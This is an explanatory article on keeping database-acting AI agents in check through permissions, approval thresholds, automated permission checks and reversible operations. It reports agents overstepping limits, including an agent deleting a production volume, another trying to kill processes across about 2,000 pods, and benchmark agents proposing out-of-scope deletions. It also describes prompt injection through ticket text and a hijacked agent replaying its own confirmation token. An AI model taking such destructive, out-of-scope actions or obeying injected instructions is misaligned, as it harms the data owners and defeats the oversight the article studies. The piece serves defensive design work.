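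This was a demonstration, and Supabase wrote that September that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. Willison explains that such an attack needs private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. A read-only connection removes the last of these in this case, because the agent can't write to the ticket. An agent that can also send email or open web pages can still send data out. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings against following instructions found in the data, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

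Large reads cost money too, because some cloud databases charge by the amount of data a query scans. At $6 per terabyte, for example, a query that joins three tables of two terabytes each costs $36, and an agent that runs 20 versions of it before getting the answer spends $720. A long result also fills the agent's context window.

### Caps, fields and cost ceilings

Google's MCP server for BigQuery, its data warehouse, limits results to 3,000 rows and by default cancels queries after three minutes. But the number of calls is unlimited, according to Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server*, and Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists a tool for fetching further pages of a result. An agent could therefore collect the whole customer table in 17 batches.

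Aerospike's query tool returns 20 records at a time by default and 256 at most, so reading the same table takes at least 196 pages. To get each next page, the agent must send back a code that typically exceeds 50 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 tokens at two or three characters per token. This may well deter more reading than the 256-record cap does.

Caps on rows and pages therefore protect the context window better than they protect customers' privacy. They can also lead an agent to mistake the first page for the full result. Aerospike adds a note when more pages exist, and a tool that also reported the total number of matches would be safer.

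Limiting the fields does more to protect privacy. The cleanup role above can read only an identifier, an account type and a login date, so even a full export of 50,000 rows contains no names or addresses. If the agent asks for every column, PostgreSQL returns an error. But an agent checking a sample cannot recognize a customer by name, so the company may want to let a human reviewer see more fields than the agent can.

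Row-level security can also restrict reads. A support agent handling one ticket usually needs only one customer's records, and a policy can limit it to those. A loose filter or an injected instruction then can't give it access to other customers' records, as long as the agent's connection doesn't use a role that bypasses the policies.

BigQuery can also limit the cost of a query. Google Cloud's *Manage BigQuery costs for Conversational Analytics API agents* describes a setting for this, `big_query_max_billed_bytes`, which applies to agents built with that API. Before running a query, the agent does a trial run to estimate how much data the query will scan. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the query fails without a charge and the agent returns an error. The bulk delete uses the same two steps, with a limit on records instead of bytes.

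The ceiling works only for customers who pay by usage, and it applies to each query separately. Google doesn't support quotas for individual agents, so it recommends putting an expensive agent in its own project with a daily quota. Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs* suggests starting with a few gigabytes a day, since raising the quota is easy.

A cost ceiling can't replace a privacy limit. At 500 bytes per row, the entire customer table is 25 megabytes, so a query could read all of it and use only about a quarter of the 100 MiB ceiling in Google's example. A row cap can't replace a cost ceiling either, because a query can scan terabytes and return a single total.

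### The work of keeping permissions narrow

The main objection to these permissions is that they are laborious to set up and can block legitimate requests. The cleanup role took five statements for one task on one table. Turning on row security also hides every row from other ordinary roles that have no policy, so an administrator has to write policies for the company's other applications before the agent can start. Even then, the agent can't do a task its permissions don't cover, such as clearing out old invoices.

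tianpan.co's *The Read-Only Ratchet* (2026) describes what tends to happen next. Developers get tired of permission errors, give the agent broad access to get it working, and plan to tighten it later, which they do only after something breaks. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. An agent can do that only if it holds, or can find, a credential that allows more than anyone intended.

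Applications were connecting to databases through a single all-powerful account long before agents did. Rietta called this account the "God User" in a 2006 paper and considers it the default for many agents today. An editorial on SQLServerCentral asks how many organizations really define narrow roles instead of making do with one or two. If companies have neglected to define narrow roles for twenty years, a safety plan that depends on them doing so looks weak.

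The site tianpan.co recommends starting with read-only access and widening it as the agent builds up a clean record. Starting narrow is easier with an agent than with an old application, because nobody yet depends on the agent having broader permissions. Jones suggests having read-only agents search a company's setup for holes, which would take over some of the labor. Restricting permissions also seems to interfere only modestly with ordinary work. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, the vendors' recommended permissions lowered success on simple tasks by at most nine percentage points on the databases where the researchers could measure the effect.

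Six months of reading without an incident, though, shows little about whether an agent writes good deletion filters. A better test would be to have the agent run the deletions in staging, under the same role it will have in production, and to check what it removed.

An agent that tidies customer records should almost never need drops, flushes, truncation or access to the backups, and withholding them takes a few lines. Most of the work is in deciding which customers it may delete, and for a job like removing duplicates, that decision can't be written as a permission.

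## The case for approval above a threshold

A person who reads the list of proposed deletions can often tell a company's duplicate customer records from its real ones, which no permission can do. People who favor approval want agents to do routine work freely but wait for approval before doing anything large, costly or hard to reverse. The approval threshold is the size or kind of operation at which the agent has to wait. The approver can be a person, or a set of rules or another model that the agent doesn't control.

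Approval is more flexible than a maximum. A maximum of 500 records per call would stop a company from deleting the records of 4,000 customers who asked for their data to be erased, whereas an approver could check the requests and allow the deletion. An approver can also stop a call that the agent's permissions allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

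### What should trigger a request

The simplest trigger is a count, such as 500 records. A share of the table, such as 5%, is the obvious alternative, and the two often disagree:

| Proposed deletion | Records | Share of table | Count above 500 | Share above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts, correct filter | 312 of 50,000 | 0.6% | Runs | Runs |
| Test accounts, loose filter | 1,140 of 50,000 | 2.3% | Asks | Runs |
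| Every price plan | 40 of 40 | 100% | Runs | Asks |
| One administrator's account | 1 of 10 | 10% | Runs | Asks |

A threshold set as a percentage of the table lets too much through on a large table, since 5% of ten million rows is 500,000, while a fixed number of records may never trigger approval on a small one. A company can use both and require approval when either is exceeded, though this causes some unnecessary approval requests for tiny tables. As with the session budget, it has to add up the records over all the calls, or an agent can avoid the threshold by splitting a deletion into smaller ones.

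Neither trigger would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it counted volumes. Stopping that call required a trigger based on reversibility, which the next section divides into classes, or on sensitivity, because the volume held production data. Sensitivity also matters for reads, because exporting 50 medical records can do more harm than deleting 5,000 log entries. The amount of money involved is a natural trigger for refunds, purchases and expensive queries.

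The last option is to require approval when an agent exceeds its usual volume. If an agent has never deleted more than 200 records in a day and now proposes to delete 1,140, someone should review the request. This threshold adapts to each table without anyone choosing a number, but a new agent has no history to compare against, and an annual cleanup will always look unusual.

For people who don't work in software, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reduces the triggers to four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Yan also built a proxy that uses a model to sort tools by consequence from their names and descriptions. In a simulated ban on each kind of action, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools of the banned kind.

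### The hints that MCP clients use

An MCP client, the part of the agent's software that connects to tools, usually has much less to go on. It can read the four hints introduced earlier, and Model Context Protocol gives an example of what each could change:

| Hint | Assumed if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | True | Show a warning if true |
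| `idempotentHint` | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

The hints describe the tool instead of the individual call, and they don't include how many records a call would affect. A client that relies on them can therefore ask for approval only before every deletion or before none. Asking every time trains people to click through without checking.

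The problem is worse when one tool handles every operation. A server for the Unblu messaging platform uses a single `call_api` tool for all of them, and unblu-mcp's *Safety & Authorization* lists it as destructive, so a client that follows the hint will ask for approval before every read. An optional second layer allows operations whose names end in "Get" or "Search" and blocks those whose names contain "Delete", but it doesn't count records either.

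A server can also supply false hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from a server they don't trust. A group working on the hints is considering whether software should evaluate some of them while the agent runs, which could allow a hint to reflect the number of records a call would affect. For now, the tool itself has to count the records and determine when to request approval.

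### The expected-loss rule

A company can base its threshold on how much harm a mistake would do. The idea of comparing expected benefits and drawbacks before software acts by itself goes back at least to Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

Multiplying the chance of a wrong selection, *p*, by the number of records, *n*, gives the expected loss in records, as before. To turn that into money, let *c* be the loss per record and *r* the share of the loss that the company can recover. If *a* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

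*p* × *n* × *c* × (1 − *r*) > *a*

For the 312 test accounts, take *p* = 2% and *c* = $5. If backups can recover 90% of the loss, the expected loss is 0.02 × 312 × $5 × 0.1, or $3.12. If nothing is recoverable, it is $31.20.

Asking for approval mostly takes up the approver's time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on what the prompt showed them. If an approver spends 33 seconds deciding and another five minutes getting back to other work, the request costs about $5.55 at $60 an hour. At that cost, the agent should delete the recoverable accounts without asking and wait for approval before deleting the unrecoverable ones.

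Solving the same inequality for *n* gives a count to put in the tool's settings:

*n* > *a* / (*p* × *c* × (1 − *r*))

With these inputs, the agent should ask for approval above 555 records when 90% is recoverable and above 55 when nothing is. A single threshold for every operation would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and *p*, the hardest to know, varies widely with how the user words the request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named its target, Claude Code never proposed an action outside the permitted scope. When the request gave a range of ticket numbers, Claude Code proposed such an action in 38% of cases, and OpenAI's Codex did in 63%.

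The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so 38% is too high for ordinary work. But if *p* were 38% for the cleanup, the expected loss would be $59.28 even with good backups. A company could get a better estimate of *p* by recording how often its staff correct the agent's selections in previews.

The formula also assumes that a wrong selection loses all *n* records, which overstates the loss from a filter that is only partly wrong. It treats a certain loss of $30 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $30 million, but most companies would not. A company should require approval for anything that could put it out of business, however small *p* is.

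### Approval fatigue

The rule also assumes that the approver catches every wrong selection. If the approver catches only a share *d* of them, asking for approval prevents only that share of the loss, so the left side of the rule must be multiplied by *d*.

People who see many prompts may catch very few problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. A high rate is expected because most prompts are for safe commands. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so many users have stopped reading commands at all.

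Anthropic also had a research vendor run a coding task with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

When *d* is 13.6%, asking for approval of the unrecoverable deletion prevents an expected loss of $4.24 but costs $5.55. The prompt gives a company in that position almost no protection, so the company needs a better review or a tool that rejects the call.

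Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval prompts with its own automated check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, these caveats are unlikely to account fully for a rate this low. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggest that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than greater trust in the agent. This matters for any system that uses past approvals to decide which actions no longer need approval.

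Asking people to approve fewer actions could make them more careful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how asking too often could backfire but not which rate would work best for real people.

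Yan's experiment shows a risk in relying on fewer prompts alone. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four consequences. That group saw only 10.9 prompts on average but blocked about 40% of the seven.

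The second group had chosen "ask" for 81% of its rules, so its members still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. For example, 59% of the second group and 35% of the first approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test that. Eighteen prompts are also too few to show the fatigue that Anthropic found after 50.

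### What the approver must see

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They had 80 volunteers each review 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent requests approval to send `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

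| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence may not have helped further, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers also refused slightly more of the safe actions as the prompts got longer. They knew that judging the actions was their job, which probably explains why even the shortest prompt did far better than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment.

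Many real prompts resemble the top two rows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that users often can't tell what a command will do. A prompt for `cargo build`, which compiles a program, looks harmless even if a malicious dependency is about to read the user's private keys. A prompt that shows only a deletion filter, like MongoDB's, has the same weakness.

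For the customer table, a useful prompt would show that the agent wants to delete 1,140 of 50,000 customers in production, and that this will also remove their orders and cannot be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. The prompt would also include the user's request, "clean up the test accounts", and a random sample of the records. If the approver sees in the sample that Ms Testa paid an invoice last month, they have a good reason to refuse.

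The tool has to produce these facts from the database. If the agent writes the description, it will repeat its own mistake and call all 1,140 records test accounts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that human oversight works only if the person can see what is happening independently of the agent. Grigorev had only the agent's plausible reasoning to rely on when he approved `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club.

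### One approval for one plan

An approval should cover one exact plan and be valid for one use. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to delete 312 accounts and then change the filter that selects them, or use the same approval again the next day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the basic requirement that an agent pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

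Zscaler's server has two ways to get that decision. If the client can show prompts, the server sends it a request in the middle of the call. The client shows a person the resource's name and the choices "delete" and "cancel". The server leaves the resource alone if the person chooses anything other than "delete" or if the connection fails. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, which documents the July revision of the standard, defines the possible answers as accept, decline and cancel. The client returns the answer and the model never writes it, so an agent tricked into calling a delete tool can't also approve the deletion.

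The confirmation token described earlier is the fallback for clients that can't show prompts. Changing any argument of the call invalidates the token, so the call can't be altered after someone approves it. But Zscaler warns that a hijacked agent can receive the token and send it back in the same turn. The token therefore doesn't prove that a person approved the call, however strong the cryptography is.

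Tying approval to a call's arguments is enough when they name one resource, but a filter can match different records when the call runs than it did at approval. Approval for a bulk tool should therefore be tied to the plan identifier and fingerprint from the preview. It should also expire, because an approved plan can become outdated.

Sometimes nobody is available to approve a call. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code, when run unattended with no permission mode set, denies calls that need approval unless a rule or script set up in advance allows them. That is safe, but a cleanup that needs approval at 2 a.m. will stop. The tool could save the plan for the morning and run a new preview before anyone approves it.

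### Automated permission checks

A second model can review calls at any hour. Since August, Claude Code has used one by default on several of its plans, a feature Anthropic calls auto mode. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, at the same rate throughout a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. A company that used both would have caught only 0.6 percentage points more than with the model alone. As Willison points out, 11% of the commands would still have run.

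Other tests give very different results. The next table has the error rates in both directions, because a check that blocks everything never misses:

| Check and test | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked or interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's earlier test | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, Yang and colleagues | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
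| Qwen Code, Yang and colleagues | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

In Yang and colleagues' test, the checks blocked permitted and forbidden actions at rates too similar to tell apart statistically. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it could delete only the user's own, a rule no approver could have known without asking.

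The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The checks now allowed 8% to 26% of the same forbidden actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents redid all the tasks with that sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. Replacing the checking model with a stronger one had not helped. Misses fell sharply in only one case, where the stronger model had refused to answer and the product treated each refusal as a block.

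The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which a busy user's instructions rarely are. Even so, the sentence about scope recommended earlier for the agent would also help whatever checks the agent's calls.

A checker also needs information about what the call will affect. Claude Code's and Qwen Code's checkers don't read tool output, and Claude Code's design does this partly to keep out malicious instructions. Even with the scope stated, checkers in a common test procedure allowed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they could see only the commands, which often gave only a job's identifier. They allowed 4% when they could also see the earlier tool output. The two-step delete has the same problem, because `execute_delete(plan_id)` doesn't show what will be deleted. The tool should send the count, the filter and the sample directly to the checker.

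In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested a cheaper kind of check in November. Given a list of yes-or-no questions about a call, a decision model returns a probability for each and writes no text. Beno ran 22 decision models on synthetic tool calls, with rules such as "permanently deletes data". Beno's default settings block permanent deletions and refer writes to a production database to the user.

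With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the rule violations and interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, the model detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. It took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, so a company could check every call. However, other models wrote and labeled the test cases, and the labels draw the same boundaries as the added examples, which favors the rules with examples. None of the rules concerns the number of records.

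When harmful calls are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most approval prompts are needless. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, interrupting 4.8% of the others produces about 48 needless prompts for every useful one, and the person answering them will soon approve out of habit. At the 0.4% that Anthropic measured, there would be about four. A decision model's probabilities also can't simply serve as *p* in the expected-loss rule, because Beno didn't test whether actions scored at 2% are harmful 2% of the time.

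Expected loss shouldn't override an explicit limit either. If a user has said to leave an account alone, the agent shouldn't delete it just because it would be easy to restore. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but allowed 16 of them. For 15 of those, it mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A company that used the expected-loss rule alone would make the same mistake.

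An agent system can combine automated checks with human approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. It approved routine actions automatically, about 90% of the time, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A bulk deletion of customer records is such a change, and if it comes up only a few times a month, the approver has time to read the sample.

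## The case for making operations reversible

The earlier filter for "test" records with no login this year matches 312 records, 212 of which are real customers. A maximum of 500 records would not block a call that uses this filter, and an approval threshold of 500 would not require anyone to approve it. People who favor reversibility think some calls like this will always get past every check, so they want agents to work where someone can undo a mistake.

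They also expect reversible operations to need fewer interruptions. In the earlier example of the expected-loss rule, backups that could recover 90% of a loss raised the approval threshold from 55 accounts to 555. Easy undo also suits agents because they use a lot of trial and error. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people.

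*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

A soft delete hides data and keeps it for a set period before removing it. In April 2026, Railway's soft delete covered only volumes that a person deleted from its dashboard. One customer deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for the data back, but an employee replied that the deletion was permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*).

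After PocketOS lost its production database through the same request, Railway extended the delay to the API, a change announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Abdelwahab describes the aim as putting the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". A delay disrupts existing scripts less than a confirmation step would, because the API still accepts the request and reports success.

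The volume is frozen during the 48 hours. Restoring it requires a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The email also alerts them to a deletion that the agent may not have mentioned.

Railway's 48-hour delay before permanently deleting a volume has confused some customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon deleted a volume, saw it still listed, and kept deleting it because the earlier attempts seemed to have failed. The success message hadn't mentioned the delay. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command. Amazon's Recycle Bin shows when each deleted volume will be permanently deleted, according to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*. Railway's delay also prevented another customer from redeploying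 a service, because the deleted volume still counted toward a storage limit (*Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*).

The 48-hour delay also applies only if the customer deletes the volume, not if they wipe it, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. Wiping a volume empties it without deleting it, and Railway's *Backups* warns that this removes all its backups too.

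The delay also doesn't help when an agent deletes rows inside a volume that stays in use. A company can instead add a column that marks a customer's row as deleted, but every query in its software then has to skip the marked rows.

### Other ways to undo a change

Soft delete can't reverse an update, because the new value has already replaced the old one. A tool can make updates reversible by saving the old values before it writes. These take up little space and let the company restore only the rows that changed, but the tool may miss changes the database makes by itself, such as deleting a customer's orders when the customer is deleted. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database for agents, calls such an undo log "a database inside the database", and someone has to build and maintain it.

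A snapshot captures the whole database at one moment, so it includes data that nobody thought to save. Restoring a nightly snapshot can lose up to a day of work. Point-in-time recovery is more precise. The database logs every change, and the recovery software starts from an older full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before a bad deletion. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a recovery window of about four weeks, which begins only after someone turns the feature on. Deleting the whole project also deletes both kinds of backup, so the guide recommends keeping another copy elsewhere.

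Canceling a database transaction before the commit leaves nothing to repair, since other users normally can't see the changes until then. After the commit, it is too late to cancel. But the database locks the changed rows while the transaction is open, so anyone else who needs to change them has to wait. A transaction can stay open for the few seconds an automated check takes, but keeping it open overnight for an approver is rarely practical.

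A branch can stay open much longer. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently while sharing its unchanged data with the original. The agent does the cleanup on the branch, someone compares the result with the original, and the company either discards the branch or applies the same deletions to production. Applying them can be difficult because customers keep placing orders in production while the agent works on the branch. A branch also contains only the database, so if the cleanup code emails each customer it removes, running it on a branch still sends real emails.

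Current branching systems perform poorly under heavy use by agents. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) tested five database systems, and none completed its benchmark. Many took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and Neon needed 43 times more storage under one kind of workload. But the benchmark reflects agents that may explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives, while a company cleaning up its test accounts needs only one branch.

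A single transaction or branch cannot cover work that spans several services. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed giving each step a compensating action that offsets it. If an import creates a customer, reserves stock and then fails to charge the card, the software releases the stock and removes the customer. This only roughly restores the starting point, because another buyer may have seen the item as sold out and gone elsewhere.

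A compensating action can itself fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents change the same data, reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. The architecture classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the non-compensable ones.

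### A rollback artifact for the customer table

For the deletion of 312 accounts, the company needs a rollback artifact from which it can reverse that one call:

| Part | Contents | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time and plan | When the call ran, with the plan identifier and fingerprint from the preview | Nobody can connect the missing customers with the call |
| Identifiers | All 312 customer identifiers | A restore may bring back the wrong customers |
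| Old values | Every column of the 312 rows | The company knows who is missing but has lost their details |
| Linked records | Orders, invoices and notes that the database deletes with a customer | Restored customers have no history |
| Restore procedure | A script that someone has already run in staging | The first test happens during an emergency |
| Expiry date | When the artifact itself disappears | The company keeps deleted customers' data forever |

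The old values include the account type, so the company can restore the 212 customers and leave the 100 test accounts deleted.

The tool should write the artifact before it deletes anything, and stop if it can't. The tool's identity should be able to add artifacts but not change or remove them, and the agent should have no access to them, as with backups. Even if the linked records bring the artifact to 5 megabytes, storing it costs less than a hundredth of a cent a month at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte.

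Even an ordinary file-storage service can make deletions reversible. In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The files were still recoverable through Dropbox.

Railway's guide recommends testing the restore procedure by restoring into a scratch database, comparing row counts, checking some recent rows, and recording how long the restore took and how old the data was. Someone has to run this test because the written instructions may be wrong. The same guide states that restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups, while Railway's other help page states that the newer ones stay on the old volume.

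Few companies seem to have practiced for an agent's mistake. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Only four had tested an incident involving AI or an agent, and 11 acknowledged that they could not fully reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems.

A late expiry date can conflict with privacy. If 4,000 customers have asked a company to erase their data, an artifact that keeps it for another year defeats the purpose. The company could instead keep the artifact for only a few days and check more carefully which records are selected before deleting them.

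### Restoring data without erasing later work

Suppose the agent deletes the 312 accounts at 10:00 and someone notices at 16:00. Restoring the whole database to 9:59 would bring back the 212 customers but erase six hours of orders, payments and address changes, which could easily do more damage than the agent did.

It is safer to restore the old data to a separate database and copy only the missing rows back to the live one. Railway's point-in-time recovery builds a second database for this purpose and leaves the original running. The restore script still has to check for conflicts. For example, a customer whose account was deleted may have signed up again, so inserting the old row would create a duplicate.

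For an update, the company can use a conditional restore, which puts back the old value only if the agent's value is still there. If the agent raised the total of order 17 from 200 to 220, the reverse statement is:

```
UPDATE orders SET total = 200
WHERE id = 17 AND total = 220;
```

If an employee has since corrected the total to 250, the statement matches no row and the correction survives.

*EvoUndo* (2026) measured how much a full restore destroys, using changes to an agent's harness rather than a database. In each case, a legitimate change followed a bad one. Restoring a full snapshot lost the legitimate change in all 300 cases. A model-written recovery program removed the bad change and kept the legitimate one in 81.0% of cases when the two affected different parts of the harness, and in 43.7% when they affected the same part. Saving only the values that a change touches worked best,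 provided those values were known and easy to restore.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran a similar test on text files. An agent's tool edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. One was a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only what the agent changed. The results were the same for all four test files:

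| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| A different paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| The same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

When a method leaves the file unchanged, the agent's mistake remains and a person has to resolve the conflict, which is slower but doesn't lose anyone's work.

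The researchers found similar problems with Git and SQLite, a small database. The usual way to undo a Git commit moves the project back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's. If the agent had committed during a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

In SQLite, the tool committed each update before returning its result, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to cancel. Conditional restores worked, and they left alone any row that someone else had changed in the meantime. In another test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and the researchers undid the agent's work by dropping the table. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the colleague's row, so a restore test that checks only for that state would miss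 the loss. These tests used one or two small examples each and no simultaneous changes, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often.

### Reversibility classes

The same study, from November 2026, sorts tool calls into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. It applies the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
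|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | 115 |

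An action belongs in R1 only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the identity the agent runs under can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action's class can therefore depend on the company's setup. For example, editing a private file can count as R1 if the software confirms before the edit that it has saved a copy. If saving fails, the edit returns to its stricter class.

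MCP's existing hints don't capture these distinctions. The researchers converted the hints for 481 of the tools into classes, and 118 of those classes differed from the study's labels. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. Using the hints would add 41 requests that the labels didn't require and omit 20 that they did. Ten tools that the study labels irreversible had a read-only hint. The hints also can't express R2, so they don't distinguish a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee from one that it can't cancel at all.

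These comparisons depend on the study's labels, which nobody has checked independently. The two authors drafted the labels with AI assistance, and one of them, Sufi, was the only reviewer. Sufi rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the labels, and 67 were stricter. Sufi agreed with the label for only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable. Mistakes matter most in that class because an agent may make changes there without asking.

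Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether reversibility reduces interruptions, and found almost no effect. They applied their rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, saving copies of files beforehand reduced approval requests from 1,904 to 1,903. This was a weak test, because the simulation covered only additions to files, and just one addition in those runs qualified. A company with rollback artifacts for its main database might see a larger reduction, but the study didn't cover that case.

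### Cordon and POLAR

A mistake can also spread over many calls, so *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's whole task inside something like a transaction. It intercepts every tool call. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if they had already been made. Emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

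In one test, an agent runs a cleanup command in a folder where it is allowed to delete files. The command looks harmless, but in the shadow copy, it deletes more files than the policy permits. Cordon discards the deletions, leaving the real files unchanged. The shadow copy provides a count of affected files even for a script with no preview of its own.

Cordon was tested on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. With no protection, all 45 effects went ahead. Imitations of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The test defined violations by the same rules that Cordon enforces, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would handle other dangers.

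In 15 scripted rollback trials, Cordon undid a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences behind, largely because it ignores files that haven't been added to Git, and the task could not continue in any trial. A fuller Git reset worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the bad step had changed file permissions.

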